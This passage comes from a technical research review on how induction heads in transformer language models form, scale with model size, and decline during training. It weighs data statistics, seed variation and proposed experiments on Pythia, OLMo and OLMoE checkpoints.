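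The experiment also lacks a comparison run that stayed on FineWeb, so we can't tell whether the heads are robust to a change of data or whether few heads change in 8,000 steps on any data. Switching to code or another language, with a comparison run, would be much more informative.

### Which word pairs produce induction heads?

Data has a clearer effect on whether induction heads form. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* describes training text with two numbers. Frequency is the share of tokens that repeat an earlier token A that was followed by a different token B. Reliability is the probability that B follows A again.

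The main experiment used 60 two-layer models. Each learned from artificial text with the word-pair statistics of ordinary web text, except that the experimenters set the frequency and reliability of repeats. They then measured the strongest head's attention to B on repeated random tokens. A fitted formula puts the boundary for a score of 0.5 at

$$r = 0.156\, f^{-0.378}$$

where $f$ is frequency and $r$ is reliability. If 1% of tokens are repeats of this kind, B must follow again about 89% of the time. At a frequency of 10%, a reliability of about 37% is enough, and at 90%, about 16%.

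Reliability matters more than frequency. Text with a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9 contains as many completed repeats as text with a frequency of 0.9 and a reliability of 0.1, since the product is 0.09 in both cases. Of the two, induction heads formed only on the more reliable text. This makes sense because a head that copies B whenever A recurs is usually right if reliability is 0.9 and usually wrong if it is 0.1.

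Repeats alone weren't sufficient, though. In a separate experiment on fully synthetic text, no head passed the attention test when the underlying process generated each token independently of the one before, even with frequency and reliability both at 0.9. Some of these models showed partial signs of induction on other measures. Near the boundary, with a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, induction heads formed only when the text also had word categories and a few very common words, as natural language does.

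Induction heads depended similarly on repetition in natural text. They didn't form when only 30% of the training passages contained a repeated word pair. Above 30%, a larger share of passages with repeats led to stronger heads but had no clear effect on when they formed.

All three of Xu's models formed induction heads, so their training data must have been on the side of the boundary where these heads form. The formula doesn't predict whether a head later declines, but differences in reliability could affect how useful copying remains once a model has learned other ways to predict the same tokens. Measuring both numbers in the Pile, Dolma 1.7 and OLMoE's training mix would show whether the three models' training data differed much in this respect.

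### Does the circuit grow with the model?

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* reports induction circuits of 3 to 11 heads in models from 124 million to about 1 billion active parameters. It concludes that the circuit grows more slowly than the total number of heads.

| Model | Heads at 50× or more | All heads | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-style, 124M | 5 or 6 | 144 | 3.5–4.2% |
| Pythia 410M | 11 | 384 | 2.9% |
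| Pythia 1B | 3 | 128 | 2.3% |
| OLMo 1B | 3 | 256 | 1.2% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4 | 256 | 1.6% |

The counts don't rise or fall steadily with model size. The circuit is largest in Pythia 410M, which also has the most heads, although Pythia 1B has more than twice as many parameters. Only those two models share an architecture family and training corpus, and two models are too few to establish how circuits scale. The parameter range is also only about eightfold.

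Circuit size depends as much on the threshold as on the model. Lowering the threshold to 10× would give Pythia 1B a circuit of 11 heads, as many as the largest circuit in the table.

Xu also reports that 17–19% of heads do identifiable specialised work at every model size, and calls this fraction conserved across an eightfold range. The three models behind that figure have 124, 160 and 410 million parameters, which is only a 3.3-fold range. The method also capped the fraction at 20.8%, because Xu examined only the top 30 of 144 heads in the smaller models and the top 80 of 384 in the largest. The six labels fit most of the selected heads, so the result had to be a little below that cap.

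Counting the heads above the noise floor for induction avoids that limit. About 18% of heads are above it in Pythia 160M and 410M, compared with 25.8% in Pythia 1B, 4.7% in OLMo and 27.3% in OLMoE. Xu acknowledges that the fraction isn't universal.

The evidence about timing covers a wider range of sizes. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* fitted the number of tokens at which induction heads begin to form in models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters:

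$$N = e^{13.26}\, B^{0.63}\, C^{0.38}$$

Here $B$ is the number of sequences in a batch and $C$ is the number of tokens in each sequence. Model size isn't in the formula because including it did not significantly improve the prediction. For Pythia's batches of 1,024 sequences with 2,048 tokens each, the formula gives about 0.8 billion tokens at every model size.

There is no comparable evidence about what happens to induction heads afterwards. Xu followed them only in models of about 1 billion active parameters, so the study can't show whether larger models lose more of them.

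### How much could be chance?

Two training runs of the same model can differ because of the random seed, which sets the initial weights and often the order of the data. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* tested this with six runs of the 51-million-parameter model that recalls a codeword. All six learned the task, but the spectral signal identified different heads in each. These were four heads in layer 0 in the run with seed 42 and heads in layers 5 to 7 in the other five runs.

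Xu summarises this as six runs that solve the task with different heads, but the results of swapping the heads between two of the runs fit that summary less neatly. The table shows accuracy after removing each set of heads, measured at step 4,000 for the seed 42 run and step 2,000 for the seed 271 run.

| Heads removed | Seed 42 run | Seed 271 run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 52.6% |
| Four picked for seed 42 (layer 0) | 15.1% | 25.1% |
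| Four picked for seed 271 (layers 6 and 7) | 83.8% | 27.3% |
| Random heads in layers 6 and 7 | 84.4% | 51.8% |

In the seed 271 run, the heads picked for seed 42 matter as much as those picked for seed 271 itself. Xu notes this and describes the seed 42 heads as common to both circuits, which contradicts the summary.

The two runs are unlikely to rely on the same four heads. The heads in a layer start with random weights, so head 3 in one run has no special connection to head 3 in another. If each run had settled on four of the 16 heads in layer 0 at random, the chance of an exact match would be 1 in 1,820. More likely, the seed 271 run depends on many heads in layer 0, so removing almost any four would hurt the model. Removing other sets of four from that layer would test this.

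The difference in layers is therefore more informative than the difference in head numbers. At step 4,000, removing all 32 heads in layers 6 and 7 barely affects accuracy in the seed 42 run, while removing four of those heads halves it in the seed 271 run. Chance can evidently affect which layers a model uses for part of a task. However, the codeword task isn't Xu's induction test, and the comparison doesn't follow heads that decline.

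Other features vary less between runs. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* reports similar formation times across three seeds in each of six training setups. Yao and colleagues found that the leading heads for choosing between "is" and "are" changed during training in all ten of their Pythia 410M runs. This turnover is therefore unlikely to be specific to one seed, even if the particular heads involved are.

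Researchers could use existing models to test whether the outcomes of declining heads vary by chance. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) includes ten training runs at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters, with 154 checkpoints per run. Each run has its own initial weights and its own mix of documents in each batch.

Accuracy was mostly stable across seeds. Two of the ten 410-million-parameter runs were outliers, and both had sudden spikes in their training loss. Runs with similar accuracy still differed in their answers to multiple-choice questions. Agreement between runs, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000 and then settled at about 0.5.

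Other collections are less suitable. Van der Wal and colleagues describe ten GPT-2 runs at two sizes, with 600 checkpoints each, which could provide a second test. A set of ten 7-billion-parameter Llama-style runs would be closer to current models, but its checkpoints aren't public.

Applying Xu's screen to the ten Pythia 410M runs would show how often declining induction heads become sink heads, duplicate-token heads or something else. The original Pythia 410M run ended with 11 induction heads, so each run would probably provide more heads to follow than Pythia 1B did. If duplicate-token heads replaced induction heads in 30% of runs, the chance of not seeing this outcome would be 70% with one run but only about 3% with ten. Seeing it in even one run would show that a dense model trained on the Pile can produce it.

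## Which experiments can separate the causes of a head's decline?

Xu's measurements show which induction heads declined and what they attended to afterwards, but not what made them decline. There are at least five possible explanations. The first token might attract more and more of a head's attention until the head stops copying. Other heads might learn to copy, so that the old head becomes redundant and inactive. The head might start to need a longer match before it copies, or take on another role. A change in the training text or the learning rate might make copying less useful. The induction score might also fall even though the head hardly changes.

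Several of these causes could apply to the same head. For example, other heads might take over its copying, and it might then attend mostly to the first token because it has nothing left to copy. The sink would then be a result of the decline rather than its cause. Either direction of causation could produce the same final model, so telling them apart requires knowing the order of events or running an experiment that changes one factor during training.

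An asterisk in the table marks a prediction that follows from reasoning about the mechanism and not from a published study.

| Explanation | Prediction | Test | Has anyone run it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sink draws the head away | With few sinks, early heads keep copying* | Follow induction heads in models trained with and without gated attention | Suitable models exist, but the induction heads still need following |
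| Other heads take over | The new heads rise first, and blocking them preserves the old one* | Compare the timing, then hold the new heads at zero during training | Only for the formation of induction heads, in a small model |
| The head becomes stricter or changes role | It responds to longer matches*, or its score for another role rises as induction falls | Longer repeats, natural text, function-vector scores, path patching | In other models, but not on Xu's declining heads |
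| The data or learning rate changes | The decline follows the change and disappears without it* | Continue training from one checkpoint with different text or learning rates | One mild change of text, without a comparison run |
| The measure misleads | The score falls, but the head still raises B's score as much as before* | Measure attention shares and the head's direct effect on B's score | Partly, through Xu's ablations |

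### Training with fewer sinks

If sinks pull heads away from induction, fewer induction heads should decline in a model with few sinks. Kim and colleagues have already trained suitable models. Gated attention multiplies each head's output by learned numbers between 0 and 1:

$$\tilde y_i = \sigma(x_i W_g) \odot y_i$$

Here $y_i$ is the head's weighted average of value vectors at position $i$, $x_i$ is the vector that the gate reads, $W_g$ is a learned matrix, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors component by component. A head can close its gate to add nothing, so it no longer needs a first token with a short value vector.

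Two models with the Pythia 410M architecture were trained on 15 billion tokens of educational web text, one with the gate and one without. At the end of training, the average attention to the first token was 8.4% without the gate and 1.3% with it. The missing step is to apply an induction screen and ablations to checkpoints from both runs.

Both measurements are necessary because the gate acts after attention. A head could keep attending to B in every test and still write nothing. The possible results would mean different things:

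| Early induction heads in the gated model | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| They attend to B, and removing them harms copying | Sinks contribute to the decline in ordinary models |
| They attend to B, but their gates close and removing them does no harm | The heads fall idle for another reason, and the sink is where idle heads rest |
| They stop attending to B | Heads can decline without a strong sink |

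The first result would still leave some doubt, because the gate changes other things besides the sinks. With the gate, the training signal reaching the first token's value vectors fell from 25 times the average for other tokens to less than 6 times, and the model's largest activations shrank from 320 to 67. Kim and colleagues also made the gated model's MLPs narrower to offset the gate's extra parameters. Repeating the comparison with another method of suppressing sinks, such as sigmoid attention, would show whether the result depends on the gate.

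Fifteen billion tokens may also be too few, since Pythia 1B's complete final circuit first appeared at 80 billion. A gated run of 80 billion tokens would be a much better test.

### Holding other heads fixed during training

An ablation at the end of training shows which components the finished model depends on, but not how one head's presence affected what another learned. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) addressed this in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* by fixing chosen activations throughout training, a method they call clamping.

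Their two-layer model labelled images of characters, like the model in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*. But their labels changed from sequence to sequence, so the model always had to copy the label from context. All eight heads in the second layer developed some induction behaviour, but Head 3 developed it first and became the strongest.

At the end of training, the model got about 98% of the sequences right with head 3 alone, and about the same with only the other seven heads. Removing any one of those seven made almost no difference. Ablating heads one at a time would have made useful heads seem to contribute nothing, as in Xu's codeword model.

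They then trained the model again with only one second-layer head active and the others held at zero. Every head could learn the task alone, but more slowly than the full model. Head 1 was the second to emerge in the full model but the third slowest to learn alone. With head 3 and just one other head active, the model learned almost as fast as with all eight. A head's development therefore depends on which other heads are learning at the same time.

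Singh and colleagues also found mixed evidence that later heads form to correct the mistakes of earlier ones. On its own, head 3 got 1,553 of the 78,400 training sequences wrong, and the other heads were not especially good at those. Head 5, for example, got 56% of them right, compared with 65% of all sequences. But when the researchers gave each head a perfect attention pattern to isolate the copying step, heads 1 and 5 made almost no mistakes on the two labels that head 3 copied worst.

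These experiments concern how induction heads form, so they don't explain why one would decline, but the same method could test that. Training would split into three branches from Pythia 1B at 6 billion tokens. The first would continue as usual. The second would keep L7·H0 zeroed out, since that head joins the final circuit late, and the third would do the same to a random head in that layer. If the three declining heads lasted longer only when L7·H0 was missing, that would be strong evidence that L7·H0 displaces them.

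A negative result would be harder to interpret, because a different head might become the replacement. The experiment would therefore have to block every new head whose induction score rises above a threshold, without blocking the original five.

### Does a replacement push the old head to zero?

A simplified calculation suggests that replacement by itself usually produces only a partial decline. Suppose each head $i$ has one weight $w_i$ and raises B's score by $k_i w_i$, where $k_i$ measures how efficiently it does so. Training minimises the remaining error plus a penalty on large weights:

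$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big(1-\sum_i k_i w_i\Big)^2 + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i w_i^2$$

At the minimum, each head's share of the total contribution is $k_i^2 / \sum_j k_j^2$. The old head's share falls to half if a new head is equally efficient, and to a fifth if the new head is twice as efficient.

Real heads interact in more complicated ways and also serve other purposes. Still, the calculation is a reason to look for a second cause when a head's pattern disappears completely, as L6·H1's did. Training may have given the head a more useful function, or copying may have become harmful where it used to help.

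The inputs to the old head could also have weakened. Singh and colleagues illustrate how parts of a circuit depend on one another with a toy model in which three learned quantities multiply together. With a single number for each, the loss and the push on $a$ during training are

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-abc)^2, \qquad -\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = (1-abc)\,bc$$

With $a=0.5$ and $b=1$, lowering $c$ from 1 to 0.1 cuts the push on $a$ from 0.5 to about 0.1. If $c$ stands for a previous-token head and $a$ for the induction head that reads from it, a weaker previous-token head would worsen the match and weaken the training signal that maintains it.

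In one trained model, a single previous-token head provided input to three induction heads, and the strongest induction head received input from three previous-token heads. When several induction heads decline together, a change in a shared input is a plausible cause. Removing the candidate previous-token heads at the checkpoint before the decline would show which induction heads depend on them.

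### Taking away the reward for copying

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Without Copying*, a study that also goes by the title *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, changed the reward for induction while leaving the text intact. Their method, Hapax, ignores the training loss on a token if the same pair of tokens has already occurred in the context:

$$\text{ignore position } j \text{ if } (x_{i-1},x_i)=(x_{j-1},x_j) \text{ for some } i<j$$

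With Hapax, the model still reads repeated text, but the loss excludes positions where copying would predict the right token, so correct copying no longer lowers the loss. This excluded 31.7% of positions for a 1-billion-parameter model with Pythia's design and training text. At the end of training, the model was 66% less accurate than an ordinary model at continuing repeated random sequences. In the ordinary model, 12 of 128 heads at some point gave more than 80% of their attention to the token that should come next, compared with only one head in the Hapax model.

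In a separate run, the team ignored the same number of positions, chosen at random. After 5,000 steps, that model's validation loss was 2.70, compared with 2.67 for the ordinary model and 3.76 for the Hapax model. Removing the training signal on repeated text therefore raises validation loss far more than training on fewer positions does.

Hapax was active from the beginning, so these results concern formation. Switching it on after induction heads had formed would be more informative about decline. If the heads then disappeared quickly, that would mean they need a continuing reward for copying. Giving repeated tokens extra weight in the loss should instead slow their decline. If a head declined at the same rate under both changes, a falling reward for copying would be an unlikely cause.

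Şahin and colleagues also tried to suppress induction heads directly, with less success. In their first attempt, they measured the penalty only on artificial sequences, and the model avoided the induction pattern there but kept using it on ordinary text. Their second attempt was the penalty that led the model to copy from positions next to B.

A head can also have a high induction score without copying. Six of the ten heads with the highest induction scores in the Hapax model made the token they attended to less likely, as did two of the top ten in the ordinary model. This is a good reason to measure a head's effect on B's score as well as its attention.

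One experiment reset the induction heads in a 160-million-parameter model, which then formed about three times the usual number. A more direct test of whether new heads replace an old one would be to reset only the new heads. If the old head's induction score recovered, it would still be capable of induction and would have declined partly because other heads were performing it. The reset should leave the optimiser's record of past updates in place so that training doesn't stall.

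### Changing the examples or the learning rate

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* describes a way to find the training examples that strengthen a particular head. It estimates how the head's behaviour would change if an example $z$ counted slightly more in training:

$$I(z) = -\nabla_{\theta} L(z)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_{\theta} f$$

Here $\theta$ contains only the head's own weights, $L(z)$ is the loss on example $z$, $f$ is a score for the behaviour, and $H^{-1}$ corrects for the curvature of the loss. If $f$ measures induction, a positive value means the example strengthens induction in that head.

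The researchers tested the estimates by retraining Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. Removing the most influential examples, at most 10% of the total, delayed the formation of induction heads, and repeating those examples sped it up. Removing or repeating random examples had little effect. Many of the influential examples were highly repetitive, such as XML files, LaTeX documents and meaningless repeated strings.

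The heads eventually reached similar scores in all the runs, so these examples affected how fast the heads formed more than their final scores. In one test, induction scores kept rising even when the researchers ignored 95% of the examples. A very broad range of text evidently supports induction, so a few unusual documents are unlikely to cause a head to decline.

To test this directly, researchers could calculate influence during the decline instead of during formation. The difficulty is that examples that strengthen one induction head also tend to strengthen the others. Removing them would probably weaken the old head and its replacements together. A better choice would be the examples with the largest difference

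$$D(z) = I_{\text{old}}(z) - I_{\text{new}}(z)$$

Repeating examples with high $D$ should favour the old head over the new one. If no small set of examples changes the balance, the text probably doesn't explain why one head wins. However, the method misses indirect effects. An example that weakens a previous-token head could make an induction head decline without directly changing the induction head's weights.

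The learning rate is easier to test, by continuing training from the same checkpoint on the same text, once with the normal schedule and once with a constant rate. Some evidence already suggests that late changes in the learning rate don't explain every decline. In the ordinary model that Şahin and colleagues trained, induction scores rose and fell within 20,000 steps, while Pythia's full training lasts about 143,000. If they kept Pythia's full-length schedule, the learning rate had barely begun to fall by then.

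Timing can also rule out some causes. OLMoE trained on more tokens than its dataset contained, so it must have reused some text near the end. If an induction head declined before that point, the reuse can't be the cause. This check requires only the public checkpoints.

### What can saved checkpoints show?

Retraining takes a lot of compute, so it makes sense to start with tests on existing models. The simplest test is to compare when the heads changed. For each head, a researcher could find the point in training when half of its total rise or fall in attention to B had occurred. If the old head reached that point well before any new head's attention to B began to rise, the new heads could not have started the decline. If the new heads rose first, they might have replaced the old one, but a third factor might instead have caused both changes.

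The measurements need to be close together. Şahin and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 100 steps in their main runs, or about every 0.2 billion tokens, and published their code and data online. They also trained two additional ordinary models with different random seeds. Eight heads passed 80% in one and nine in the other, and the scores again rose and then fell. These runs used different hardware and number formats, so they aren't exact repeats, but they are still good evidence that the decline of induction heads in models like Pythia 1B isn't specific to one seed.

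Other releases suit different tests:

| Models | Best use | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Restarting training on the original text in the original order | One main run at each size |
| PolyPythias | Comparing outcomes across ten seeds | No model above 410 million parameters |
| OLMoE | Following L6·H1 itself | The first public checkpoint comes after induction has formed |

Tests with longer repeats would show whether a head now needs a longer match than it did earlier in training. A researcher could vary the number of matching tokens from one to five and measure the head's attention to the token that followed the earlier occurrence. Existing results suggest that match length matters. In Pythia 1B at 6 billion tokens, Xu found five heads that passed a screen requiring at most about 16% of attention on that token after a one-token match. On long repeats, 12 heads in Şahin and colleagues'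 similar model passed 80%. Their count covers many checkpoints, which accounts for some of the gap, but several of those heads probably needed more than one matching token even early in training.

Stricter matching can't be the whole explanation, because the scores on long repeats also fell, as they did in Yin and Steinhardt's study.

Experiments on natural text need an additional control, because a model can often guess the next word without copying. Şahin and colleagues measured a model's accuracy on Wikipedia passages shown once and on the same passages repeated. The difference indicates how much repetition helps. Removing a former induction head under both conditions would show whether the head contributes to that benefit.

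Analysing the weights can suggest which heads feed one another, but it is less reliable. One common measure multiplies the output matrix of an early head by the query, key or value matrix of a later one:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\|W_O^{\text{early}}\, W^{\text{late}}\|_F}{\|W_O^{\text{early}}\|_F\, \|W^{\text{late}}\|_F}$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the overall size of a matrix. Singh and colleagues found that the score identified the strongest connections in their small model, but was much noisier than ablation. It also does not account for which signals occur in the text. For OLMoE, which normalises queries and keys, the score would be best used only to choose connections for path patching.

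### Testing OLMoE's L6·H1

L6·H1 lost its induction pattern completely and became a duplicate-token head, yet the final model still depends on the head. The tests above could narrow down why it changed, starting with the one that needs the least compute.

The first step is to measure how much attention the head gives to B, the first A, the first token and the token after B at every public checkpoint. By the formula inferred earlier, the head initially gave up to 38% of its attention to B. If that attention moved directly to the first A while the first token's share stayed low, a sink would be an unlikely cause. If the first token's share rose temporarily, a sink would remain a possible cause.

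Measuring the token after B would test for the workaround that Şahin and colleagues found, since an earlier head may have copied B's identity to that token. The same workaround can't occur at the first A, because it comes before B and the causal mask blocks information from later tokens.

Next, the researcher would lengthen the match, for instance with "X A B … X A". If L6·H1 attended to B again when X also matched, it would be a stricter induction head. If it still attended to the first A, it would more likely have changed roles. Its high duplicate-token score makes the second result more plausible, but a one-token match can't distinguish between the two explanations.

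The third step is to find out at which positions the head's output matters. Şahin and colleagues replaced a head's output with its average only at the last position, to avoid disturbing information stored earlier in the text. Doing this to L6·H1 at the second A would test the assumption that it contributes there. If accuracy hardly fell, the head's importance would come from what it writes at earlier positions, rather than from its attention from the second A to the first. If accuracy fell sharply, path patching from L6·H1 to L7·H0, L9·H8 and L12·H14 could test whether it helps those heads find B.

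The timing of the decline would then help show whether other heads replaced L6·H1. By 41 billion tokens, three of the four final heads passed the screen, including at least one that had not passed at formation. If L6·H1 was still attending strongly to B at that checkpoint, at least one new head rose before L6·H1 declined. If L6·H1 had already stopped, establishing the order would require checkpoints between 20 and 41 billion tokens. It would also be useful to track L7·H15, because a simultaneous decline in both heads would suggest that a shared input was the cause.

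A transplant between checkpoints could test that possibility. Şahin and colleagues fed the output of an early layer from a partly trained model into the same model with its initial random weights. The highest induction score rose from 0.076 to 0.122, and the heads that responded most were among the strongest induction heads at the end of training. The previous-token information in that output was enough to reveal a weak tendency towards induction already present at initialization.

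For L6·H1, the equivalent experiment would be to feed the final head the inputs it received when induction formed. If it attended to B again, the main change would be in its inputs. Putting the head's early weights into the final model would test whether the main change was in its weights instead. If neither experiment restored attention to B, the result would be hard to interpret, because the model may represent the same information differently after trillions of tokens.

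Only the last step requires new training. At 20 billion tokens, the run would split into three branches. The first would hold the late-joining head L9·H8 at zero, the second would hold a random layer 9 head at zero, and the third would continue normally. If L6·H1 kept its induction pattern only in the first branch, L9·H8 would be a cause of L6·H1's decline. Şahin and colleagues used about 576 GPU-hours for each 1-billion-parameter run of up to 40 billion tokens. OLMoE would need more compute per token because it has 7 billion parameters in total, so dating the decline first would avoid training for longer than necessary.
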